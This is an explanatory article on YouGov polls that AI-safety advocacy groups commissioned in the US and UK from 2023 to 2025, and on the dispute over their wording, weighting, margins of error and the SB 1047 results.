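# AI safety polls that YouGov ran for advocacy groups, 2023–2025, and the dispute over what they show

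## Who paid for these polls, and how does YouGov carry out a poll for a client?

Between 2023 and 2025, several organisations that want stricter rules for artificial intelligence paid YouGov, a British online polling company, to survey American and British adults about the technology. Questions included whether AI might wipe out humanity and whether governments should slow its development, license its developers or ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. One poll was about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Large majorities agreed with the sponsors, who presented this as a public mandate. Critics replied that the questions were leading, or that respondents were agreeing with ideas they had hardly considered.

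Advocacy groups commissioned these polls. The client pays for a commissioned poll, usually proposes the questions, and decides which results to publicise. This is ordinary practice in polling. YouGov's editorial staff also run their own surveys, some of them about AI, so readers can't tell from the phrase "a YouGov poll" whether an outside client commissioned it.

### The sponsors and their aims

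The first client was the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023. In the report of its first poll, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI wrote that the field had no organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. It also meant to "pressure lawmakers to take action", and to use its polling to show policymakers that their constituents needed them to act. AIPI had therefore committed itself to a conclusion before it did most of its polling. AI Impacts, a research group that compiled a list of AI polls, described AIPI as "a pro-caution advocacy organization". This open aim is a good reason to read the questionnaire, though it does not make the results wrong.

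ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, commissioned two British polls. It announced the first in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), a week before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The second, reported in *2025 Poll Results* (2025), tested public support for measures that ControlAI was already promoting, including a licensing regime and the monitoring of large computing clusters.

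Economic Security Project Action, a US advocacy group, was one of the organisations behind SB 1047. In September 2024, while the bill was on its way to Newsom, the group asked registered voters across the United States two questions about it and published the answers in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Because the sample was national, most respondents could not vote in California.

The latest of these polls, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, looks more academic than the others. It is a long study by Diffusion.Au, a research organisation, and CPS Insights, and YouGov collected the data. It sorts the British public into six "mindsets", but it also tests campaign messages second by second to learn which would win support for what it calls "sensible AI safeguards".

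A less obvious client is the Institute for Family Studies, a Virginia think tank that researches marriage and child welfare. In 2025 it used YouGov for three polls that touched on whether Congress should bar states from regulating AI. Its scholars had criticised the idea before they asked voters about it, as Toscano and Bailey (2025) acknowledge in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. The second poll, in the institute's *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, was mainly about chatbots and children. The third, in the institute's *Poll*, returned to the state laws when Republican leaders considered attaching the ban to a defence bill. These surveys resemble the others in client and pollster, but none of them asks about extinction or superintelligence, so they are most useful as a comparison.

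### Who fielded what

Lists of AI polls often mix up who conducted which poll, especially those for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), because YouGov conducted its first two surveys and readers assume it conducted the rest. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports the second of them. A month later, AIPI polled Californians with Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns on AI policy. AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* refers only to "web panel respondents" and names no polling company. The same is true of AIPI's later California polls, including those on SB 1047. AIPI reported a margin of error of ±4.4 points for 1,105 Californians, compared with ±3.2 for the 1,118 voters YouGov had interviewed in September. Because the samples were nearly the same size, the difference suggests much heavier statistical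 adjustment in California.

No YouGov poll is known for the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian association whose polling people also sometimes credit to YouGov. Roy Morgan ran the group's one known poll of this kind by text message (*Majority of Australians believe artificial intelligence (AI) creates more problems*, 2023). Roy Morgan asked 1,481 Australians aged 16 and over whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 20% said that it does. Half the sample had to agree or disagree that AI creates more problems than it solves, and the other half got the reverse statement. This guards against acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them.

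Citations of these polls sometimes name YouGov but not the client. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, keeps a list called *Polls and surveys* that credits a British result on "superhuman AI" only to YouGov. The figures match those from ControlAI's October 2023 poll.

| Sponsor | Fielding firm | Fieldwork | Sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | YouGov | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 | US voters |
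| AI Policy Institute | YouGov | 2–6 September 2023 | 1,118 | US voters |
| ControlAI | YouGov | 18–19 October 2023 | Not in the release | British voters |
| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 11–13 September 2024 | 1,136 | US registered voters |
| ControlAI | YouGov | 16–17 January 2025 | 2,344 | UK adults |
| Institute for Family Studies | YouGov | 18 June 2025 | 763 | Americans who voted in 2024 |
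| Institute for Family Studies | YouGov | September 2025 | 2,000 | Voting-age Americans |
| Institute for Family Studies | YouGov | November 2025 | 1,000 | US voters |
| Diffusion and CPS Insights | YouGov | 27 November–19 December 2025 | 2,911 | UK adults |
| Campaign for AI Safety | Roy Morgan | 9–11 August 2023 | 1,481 | Australians aged 16 and over |
| AI Policy Institute and Encode Justice | Not named | 25–26 October 2023 | 1,105 | Californians |

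Two of the institute's sample sizes are uncertain. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, give the June sample as 1,000, but the original post gives 763. Perhaps YouGov interviewed 1,000 adults, of whom 763 had voted, and the November figure of 1,000 may also include nonvoters. The table omits Toscano and Stone's own survey of almost 6,200 Americans because a different company carried it out.

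Counting press releases would also overstate the number of polls. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) based at least two releases on its July 2023 interviews: its launch release and *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* (2023).

### From the client's draft to a weighted sample

The client has the most influence at the first stage, when the questions are written. It picks the subject and usually brings a draft, and YouGov's staff can suggest changes. YouGov's *Methodology* says that the company aims for questionnaires that are neutral and easy to understand, and that it often shuffles the order of questions and answers to reduce bias. AIPI and ControlAI did not say in their releases how much YouGov changed their drafts. A client that describes a bill to respondents chooses which provisions to mention, and no later step can undo that choice.

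A client can order a whole survey or buy space on an omnibus, a survey that carries questions from several clients. Economic Security Project Action used an omnibus. This option is cheaper, but respondents may answer another client's questions just before they reach the client's own.

YouGov then chooses whom to ask from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take online surveys in return for points that they can exchange for small sums of money. The British panel has more than 400,000 active members, according to the *Consumer Insights Tracker Technical Report* of the Food Standards Agency, a government body that also uses YouGov. Any adult can join, but panellists cannot choose their surveys. YouGov invites a selection that resembles the population in age, sex, education, past vote and similar traits, and only the people it invites can answer.

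YouGov can make that selection by matching, which it explains in a note on the website of the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). It first draws a random sample of the target population from records that include people outside its panel. It does not interview the people in this sample. Instead, for each of them, it looks for one or more panellists who are as similar as possible on traits recorded in consumer and voter databases. For example, if the sample includes a 60-year-old woman in Ohio without a degree, a similar panellist answers in her place.

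The method works if the stand-in also thinks like the woman in the draw. That may not hold for questions about AI, because everyone on the panel is comfortable enough online to take surveys there. YouGov replies that internet access is now so common that people with and without it hold mostly indistinguishable views, and that telephone pollsters, who typically reach fewer than 10% of the people they try, also have to make assumptions. Both points are fair, but neither is a test of whether panellists differ from other people about AI in particular.

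Fieldwork usually takes one to five days. YouGov then discards respondents who rushed, contradicted themselves or repeatedly gave the same answer. It weights the rest, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population more closely. In the September 2024 poll, it weighted by gender, age, race, education, region and 2020 presidential vote. The weights ranged from 0.35 to 3.5, so one respondent's answer could count ten times as much as another's.

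Weighting corrects only for the traits that go into it. The Diffusion survey's weights used age, gender, region, ethnicity and education, but not past vote. Of its respondents, 14.7% recalled voting Conservative in the 2024 general election, compared with the party's actual share of 23.7%. Diffusion attributes the gap to faulty memory, a well-documented problem, but a shortage of Conservative voters in the sample would produce a similar gap.

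### What the margin of error measures

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would move a result in 95 of 100 samples. For the September 2024 poll the published figure is ±3.1 points, and anyone can check it:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 + CV²) / n)

Here p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of interviews, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and it grows as the weights become more unequal. The poll had 1,136 interviews and a CV of 0.37. At p = 0.5, where the margin is widest, the first two terms multiply to 0.98. In the last term, 1 + 0.37² is 1.1369; dividing by 1,136 and taking the square root leaves 0.0316. The product is 0.031, or 3.1 points. (The formula printed with the results omits the factor of 0.98 and would give 3.16.)

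With equal weights the margin would have been 2.9 points, so weighting reduced this poll's precision about as much as losing 137 interviews would have. The loss can be much larger. Diffusion deliberately interviewed extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters in marginal seats, then gave their answers less weight to correct for this. It reports a margin of ±2.7 points for 2,911 people, which a simple random sample of about 1,300 would have matched.

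Under its results, Economic Security Project Action printed the standard caution that the margin of error does not reflect bias in who joins the panel or who answers a particular survey. YouGov says the margin also excludes the effects of question wording and of respondents giving answers that make them look good. Results for subgroups, such as Republicans or people under 30, have wider margins than results for the full sample.

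A more basic problem is that the formula assumes a random sample, and an opt-in panel is not one. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) allows pollsters to quote precision for such samples only if they describe the underlying model and how they checked its assumptions. AIPI's 2023 releases gave margins of ±3.3 and ±3.2 points without that description. Still, most of the disputed majorities exceed the opposition by tens of points, and sampling chance cannot explain gaps that large, though question wording might.

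### Tables, disclosure and the press release

A client may keep its results private, but if it publishes any of them in Britain, the rules of the British Polling Council, to which YouGov belongs, apply. Under the Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, a published report must name the client and give the dates, method, population and sample size. Within two working days, the pollster must also post its full tables, with the exact questions in the order asked, or supply them on request. The client can withhold other findings from the same survey unless they are relevant to the published topic or cast doubt on the published result. The Council holds the pollster and client jointly responsible. ControlAI's 2023 release linked to the full results but omitted the sample size.

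The British Polling Council's remit covers only disclosure. The Council explains in *Making A Complaint* that it cannot respond to complaints about question wording, so a pollster that publishes a slanted question in full has followed the rules.

American polling practice is based on AAPOR's code, a professional standard without the force of law. The 2021 version was in force when YouGov ran these polls. As AAPOR (2023) summarised it, researchers must name the sponsor, the original funder if different, and whoever conducted the work. They must also publish the exact wording and any earlier material likely to influence the answers. AIPI linked its releases to toplines (the exact questions with overall results) and crosstabs (the same questions with results by group). It did not name its own funders there.

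YouGov lets clients decide whether and how to publish their data. The client writes the press release, and most readers never go on to the tables. Errors can occur at this stage. AIPI's launch release, for example, gives both 83% and 86% for the same answer about an accidental catastrophe. Under the current AAPOR code, pollsters must correct a client's factual distortions, and must do so publicly if the client made them in public. A difference over interpretation is not necessarily a distortion under the code, so a sponsor has considerable freedom to describe majority support as a mandate.

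## What did the polls find about extinction, slowing AI down and superintelligence?

On nearly every question in these polls, more respondents chose the cautious answer than the alternative. Support was highest for developing AI slowly and for making companies prove their systems are safe. It was lower for bans and legal pauses, and on some questions a quarter or more of respondents took neither side. These details are often missing from the press releases because sponsors merged several answers into one figure or left out unsure respondents.

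### American voters in July 2023

AIPI's first YouGov poll asked in several ways about slowing AI down. The table gives the main results on pace and regulation, and its quotations come from AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022). The last column is 100 minus the percentages for both sides. In the row on a federal agency, the remaining 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

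| Proposal | In favour | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately", against "We should speed up development" (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", against developing and deploying it more quickly | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| Agreeing that a halt to AI progress, or a significant slowdown, would be good | 62% | 26% | 12% |
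| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Advanced models must demonstrate safety before release (after brief arguments) | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| Licences for developers, safety evaluations and independent audits (after brief arguments) | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| A federal agency to regulate AI | 56% | 14% | 30% |

Support shrank as the proposals for slowing AI down became more drastic. Voters who wanted to go slowly outnumbered those who wanted to speed up by 74 points. Supporters of a legally enforced pause outnumbered opponents by only 24 points and fell just short of a majority, which AIPI fairly reported as "about half of voters".

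One question in AIPI's poll asked whether "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed while 11% disagreed. The wording came from a public statement that many prominent AI researchers had signed, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. YouGov had put the same sentence to 2,000 people in June, and 55% agreed. People who agreed did not necessarily think extinction was likely, since someone can want governments to guard against a remote danger.

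The other question asked how concerned voters were about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race. The answers were:

- extremely concerned: 24%
- very concerned: 19%
- somewhat concerned: 33%
- not at all concerned: 18%

AIPI wrote that the 76% of voters with any degree of concern "believe" AI could eventually pose such a threat. The Hill repeated this, writing that voters "thought" it could. But a person may be somewhat concerned about something they consider improbable. Excluding the "somewhat concerned" leaves 43%.

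AIPI added up answers in the same way when it reported how likely voters thought it was that AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event", and its release gives the result as both 83% and 86%. According to AI Impacts, 28% called this extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely and 7% not at all likely. The first three answers add up to 86%, so that is the correct figure, and no combination of the answers gives 83%. The four answers cover 93% of the sample, which suggests that voters had no "not very likely" option. If so, anyone who thought a catastrophe was possible but improbable had to choose between "somewhat likely", "not at all likely" and no opinion.

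In the same survey, 54% of voters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, within five years. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) called survey results on extinction risk and the arrival of human-level AI "striking but misleading". It noted that when people answer open-ended questions, they don't seem to expect AI to transform the world soon.

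### How a mistaken figure spread

The comparison that campaigners quote most from this poll seems to combine the results of two questions. In its launch release, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development, "compared to just 8%" who preferred speeding it up. On the question about slowing development and deployment, 72% preferred slowing down and 12% gave the opposite answer. On the question about going "slowly and deliberately", 82% took the cautious side and 8% took the opposite side. The mix-up was probably a slip, because 82% to 8% would have served AIPI's case better.

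News outlets reported the figure differently. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gives 82% to 8%, a pair that appears in the results, and 86% for a catastrophe. The Hill gave only the 72%, which is correct by itself.

Other groups repeated figures from the release. PauseAI lists 72% to 8% and the mistaken 83% on its website, and describes the respondents as "US citizens", although YouGov interviewed voters. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the Sentience Institute, which tracks American opinion on the moral status of AI, cites the same 72% to 8%, alongside its own survey, as "clear evidence" that the public supports slowing AI. It also gives 72% to 15% for a more detailed version of the question, figures that AI Impacts does not list.

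The mistake changes little, because a large majority favoured slower development on both questions. Replacing "concerned" with "believe" matters more, and readers can't detect it by checking the arithmetic.

### Unknown threats and superintelligence in September 2023

The second YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) moved from general worry to specific policies. AIPI reported that 73% of voters thought AI companies should be liable for harms from the technology they create, while 11% thought they should not. It also reported that 64% supported a government-created organisation to audit AI and 14% opposed it.

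A question about priorities is harder to interpret. AIPI reported that voters preferred addressing "powerful unknown threats" to "weaker known near term threats" by 46% to 22%, which leaves 32% who chose neither. The toplines of a later AIPI survey show how it worded such a question. AIPI ran that survey in May, apparently in 2024, and did not name the firm that conducted it. AIPI probably reused its 2023 wording, because another question still dates the American chip export controls of October 2022 to "last year".

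Respondents first read a case for dealing with present threats, which said that AI already causes problems "from misinformation to bias" and that trying to regulate unknown problems is "a fool's errand". They then read that the biggest dangers lie ahead and "could be catastrophic", and that safety checks before release could cover even unknown future models. Finally, they chose between "weaker but known threats today" and "unknown but more dangerous threats in the future".

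In the May survey, 53% chose the unknown threats, 19% chose the known ones, and 28% did not know. This is weak evidence that the public shares AIPI's priorities. The question gives an argument for each side, but the answer options are worded as if one group of threats is worse, so a voter who considers misinformation or bias the greater danger has no suitable answer.

AIPI also simplified a question about caution. The headline of its *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* presented a 71% to 29% result as voters saying that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. AI Impacts summarises the choice as one between caution to reduce risks and avoiding too much caution in order to see benefits. Someone can favour caution and still expect AI to do more good than harm. The two shares add up to 100%, so the question evidently had no "not sure" option. Asked whether companies should open-source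 powerful models, which means releasing them for anyone to use and alter, 47% were opposed, 23% were in favour and 30% took neither side.

The result on superintelligence does not appear in either of AIPI's September releases. AIPI shared it exclusively with the news site Vox, according to a summary on the website Multiplatform.AI, which reported that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI. Vox's headline was "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you.'" In a passage from the article reprinted by Mind Matters (2023), Sigal Samuel wrote that social media had taught Americans to distrust technology executives and that they were now questioning whether the benefits of AGI outweighed its drawbacks. The 63% majority justifies the "no" in the headline, but it does not show that the "no" was firm, because the percentage does not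 measure how strongly people held their views.

### British opinion, 2023 to 2025

YouGov first polled British voters for ControlAI in October 2023. ControlAI reported that 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. A larger share, 74%, agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, while 57% favoured slowing the increase in AI capabilities and 24% opposed it.

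Slowing AI down was slightly less popular than banning its most advanced form, possibly because slower progress would affect tools that people already use, whereas nobody had yet used a superintelligent system. A person could want better chatbots soon and still oppose building anything smarter than humans.

ControlAI did not report what share of people opposed the treaty or what share were unsure. Support was 60% among people who had voted Remain in the Brexit referendum and 69% among those who had voted Leave. If overall support was 60%, it must have been below 60% among people who had not voted in the referendum. ControlAI nevertheless wrote of a "broad, demographically and politically diverse mandate".

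In ControlAI's release, 74% agreed that companies should have to register large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models, while 8% disagreed and 18% did not know. On regulating the creation of models, as opposed to their deployment, the figures were 71%, 9% and 20%. ControlAI regarded the low "don't know" shares as a sign of real support, since people could easily have declined to answer such technical questions. The low shares could equally reflect people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes, since few can have had a view on registering training runs before YouGov asked.

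ControlAI reported that 87% of respondents to the second poll, in January 2025, supported a "safety regime for AI development", which PauseAI describes more specifically as a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. A licensing regime had 71% support, and 82% backed mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute. Respondents also supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment (75%) or repeatedly improve itself (63%). A ban on smarter-than-human AI had 60% support, the lowest figure ControlAI published for any measure. ControlAI's summary omits the shares of respondents who opposed each measure or answered "don't know".

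Four subjects appear in both polls, though ControlAI describes them differently each time:

| Subject | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 60% for an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans |
| Speed | 74% for preventing AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 73% for halting the quick development of superintelligence |
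| Computing | 74% for registering large training runs | 76% for monitoring large computing clusters |
| Liability | 79% for holding technology companies liable for harms | 82% for legal frameworks that hold companies accountable for harms |

No figure moved by more than three points in the 15 months to January 2025. This counts against the explanation that the 2023 results were a passing reaction to news coverage before the AI safety summit, in which case support should have fallen.

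The steady total is weaker evidence that British adults hold settled views on superintelligence. The same client commissioned both polls from the same company, so if the 2023 questions led people to agree, similar questions in 2025 would have had about the same effect. YouGov also drew a new sample instead of following individuals, so the polls can't show whether many people changed their minds in opposite directions. And since the descriptions differ, a change in opinion might have cancelled out the effect of a change in wording. A treaty between countries and a domestic prohibition are different policies, and people could reasonably support only one of them.

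American results on a repeated question were less stable. The share of voters who agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" fell from 62% in AIPI's July 2023 poll to 50% in its May survey, while disagreement rose from 26% to 33%. YouGov fielded the July poll but may not have fielded the May one, so the drop could reflect a change in opinion or a different panel.

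In the UK Compass study, for which YouGov collected data in December 2025, Diffusion found that 85% of respondents thought the UK needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. It also found that 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. The question about regulation set new laws against voluntary guidelines, with no option for enforcing existing law, and did not mention superintelligence. Diffusion nevertheless called the demand for regulation "settled ground" and said it had been climbing for years. As evidence, it cited a tracking survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, in which support for regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. It then added to this trend its own 85% and an 89% result from another Ada Lovelace poll, on whether safety should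 take priority over speed. These later figures come from different questions, so they can't show that support kept climbing.

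## How much did the wording change the answers?

Support for pausing AI development ranged from 51% to 69%, depending on how and when pollsters asked. Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 78%, mostly because pollsters worded the question differently.

### The pause

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI researchers to stop developing certain large systems for at least six months. YouGov, which was not polling for a client, told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which 69% favoured and 13% opposed. This looks like a leading question because it mentioned only people who wanted a pause.

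YouGov tested that possibility the same month. In a new poll of 1,000 adult citizens, it randomly gave each respondent one of three versions:

- a plain question about a six-month pause, with no letter and no arguments: 57% support, 22% oppose
- the original question: 61% support, 19% oppose
- the original question plus critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits: 60% support, 20% oppose

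Even with the original wording, the result was eight points lower than before, so something other than wording must explain most of the drop. YouGov notes that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out.

About 333 people answered each version, and with groups that small, chance alone can separate two results by 7 points. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". The experiment could have missed a 5-point effect, but probably not a 15-point one.

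Elsey and Moss (2023) tested a more neutral version of the pause question for the think tank Rethink Priorities in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, added the view of others who disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. Support for the pause was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. They suggest that their wording may explain the lower figure, but they also used a different panel, Prolific, and polls can disagree even when the questions are nearly identical. In the same survey, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth University had found 55% with a very similar question three months earlier, a gap of 15 points, compared with nine on the pause.

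### Concern about extinction

In YouGov's first poll, 46% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. They had just read about "profound risks" in the pause question, which might have alarmed them. In the second poll, YouGov put the pause question later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% chose. Again, 46% were concerned.

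Naming a threat seems to raise concern about it. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, 43% were concerned. Yet 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, which is only one way it could end. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, which gives a rough idea of how many people will express concern about almost anything on such a list. The share concerned about AI was well above that.

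Answers to questions about probability are much less stable. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, without setting a time limit, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. When Elsey and Moss asked about specific periods, 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. AI Impacts reports that one survey found a median probability of 1% for extinction by 2100 and another found 15%.

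How a pollster describes AI may also affect the answers. Monmouth described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Elsey and Moss found 48%, but their answer scale also had more steps, which may have drawn people away from the middle.

### Leaving out the middle

AIPI's July 2023 poll asked voters to choose between slowing AI down and speeding it up, and 72% chose slowing down. Public First, a research company, also offered "around the same pace". According to AI Impacts, 39% of Public First's respondents chose that option, 33% chose slowing down and 11% chose acceleration. Slowing down was still three times as popular as speeding up, but it did not have a majority. Some of AIPI's 72% may have been content with the current pace and picked the nearest answer available.

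The choice of arguments also affected the answers. When Data for Progress, another polling group, wrote its own messages for and against slowing down AI, respondents split 56% to 35%, much closer than the 82% to 8% split that followed AIPI's arguments.

### The SB 1047 polls

At least eight polls asked about SB 1047, and the bill's supporters commissioned the first and one of the last. Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, paid for a California poll in May 2024. That poll appears to be the one reported in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, commissioned a YouGov poll in September.

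AIPI polled Californians three times on its own, starting with the July survey reported in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. It ran a fourth poll with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision, reported in Rosenblatt's memo *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

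| Sponsor | Fielding firm | Fieldwork, 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | None against | 77% | Not published in the summary |
| AIPI | Not named | 9 July | 1,000 California voters | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | Not named | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | Not given in the release | 65% | 25% |
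| California Chamber of Commerce | Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Not named | August | Californians | Both sides | 70% | Not reported |
| Economic Security Project Action | YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 US registered voters | None against | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI and Dean Ball | Not named | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

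The eighth poll, by the Latino Community Foundation, found 75% support among Latino voters in California, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

Lawmakers also amended the bill over the summer to meet many of the objections of Anthropic, an AI developer, so the September polls were about a somewhat different text. AIPI had tested several of Anthropic's proposals in early August and reported that voters rejected them. For example, 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before harm occurred, while 17% preferred to hold companies liable only afterwards.

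### Two one-sided descriptions

Economic Security Project Action's question said that companies would have to test their most powerful systems for safety risks and add "reasonable safeguards" to any that could cause catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons. The question mentioned no costs or critics. David Binder Research had used almost the same description in May.

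The two polls otherwise had little in common. David Binder Research interviewed likely California voters, drawn from the voter file, by phone and online. YouGov interviewed registered voters across the country from its opt-in panel. They still found nearly the same support, 77% and 78%, so the high figure probably comes from the shared description rather than from YouGov's panel.

Bold Decision described the bill very differently. It told respondents that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that "small startup companies" could be fined tens of millions of dollars for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and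 up to 11 million jobs within five years.

Under those conditions, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. According to Rosenblatt's summary, voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 could hurt innovation and jobs. But Bold Decision raised that concern itself before asking voters' opinion of the bill, and never asked whether they shared it.

Acquiescence cannot explain both sets of results, because most of Bold Decision's respondents did not agree. It may have raised some of AIPI's figures, though. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reproduces the full results of AIPI's July poll, which asked respondents whether they supported or opposed each of eight provisions. A majority supported every provision, and no more than 13% opposed any of them. Respondents still distinguished between the provisions, with 74% supporting safety measures for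 advanced models but only 53% supporting a new state division to oversee developers.

### The charge of push polling

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, told The American Prospect that Bold Decision's question was the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Teri Olle of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill also thought the question was badly biased and that AIPI's was much fairer.

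Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to its financial penalties. She also had a point about the agency, since the bill still included the new state division when Bold Decision did its interviews. The reference to small startups is harder to defend because, as Lovely notes, the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, above the estimated cost of any model known at the time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) also lists the range of developers covered among the points opponents had misstated.

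A push poll is persuasion disguised as a survey. Bold Decision interviewed an ordinary sample and reported its answers, so it is more accurate to accuse the poll of asking a leading question. The Chamber made matters worse by getting the result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full wording later the same day.

The charge also applies, less severely, to the bill's supporters. About two weeks after Olle's criticism appeared, her organisation's national affiliate commissioned the YouGov poll. Its question described the bill more accurately than Bold Decision's did, but it gave no opposing argument and didn't mention that anyone objected.

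### Taking away "not sure"

In a YouGov poll sponsored by Economic Security Project Action, 78% of respondents supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% answered "not sure." The next question asked whether Governor Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no third answer, and 80% chose signing while 20% chose rejection. Forcing a choice therefore added eight points to the opposition but only two to support. The sponsor nevertheless led its press release with the 80%.

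AIPI had asked Californians a similar question in July, with the option to say they were unsure. In that poll, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% did not know. Among those who chose a side, 79% were for signing, almost exactly the share in YouGov's poll. The match may be partly luck, because the populations and descriptions differed. But it shows that a poll can report about 80% support even when a third of voters have no view.

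Another question in AIPI's July survey suggests that a forced choice can easily create opinions. When AIPI asked whether people supported SB 1047, 22% were not sure. It later asked whether the bill was too aggressive, "just right" or not aggressive enough, apparently without a "not sure" option. Nearly everyone answered, and 60% said "just right". The people who answered must have included some who had been unsure whether they supported the bill.

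### Did support grow over the summer?

AIPI's figures rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August and 70% later that month. The first step could easily be chance. The margins of error were ±5.2 and ±4.9 points, and for a difference between two independent polls the margins combine like this:

√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1

A six-point rise is within that range. Opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, so the bill's lead went from 39 points to 40. But the share who took neither side fell from 22% to about 10%, a drop too large for chance to explain well. Voters may have learned about the bill in the meantime, or AIPI may have asked the question differently.

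An increase from 59% to 70% would be harder to dismiss if the later poll had a similar margin. The early August release also has a 70% figure, but that is the share who agreed most with supporters' arguments. By mid-September, support was 62% in the poll with Ball.

### A questionnaire by both sides

Dean Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and was sceptical of regulating AI. He wrote the questions with Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, after criticism of the earlier polls. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the supporters' account in Astral Codex Ten, describes the poll as an "adversarial collaboration" meant to find a fair wording. AIPI's release includes no comment from Ball on the results. In a post after the veto, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Ball warned the bill's supporters against joining a wider "anti-AI" movement, though he admitted that public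 sentiment might make that the easiest course.

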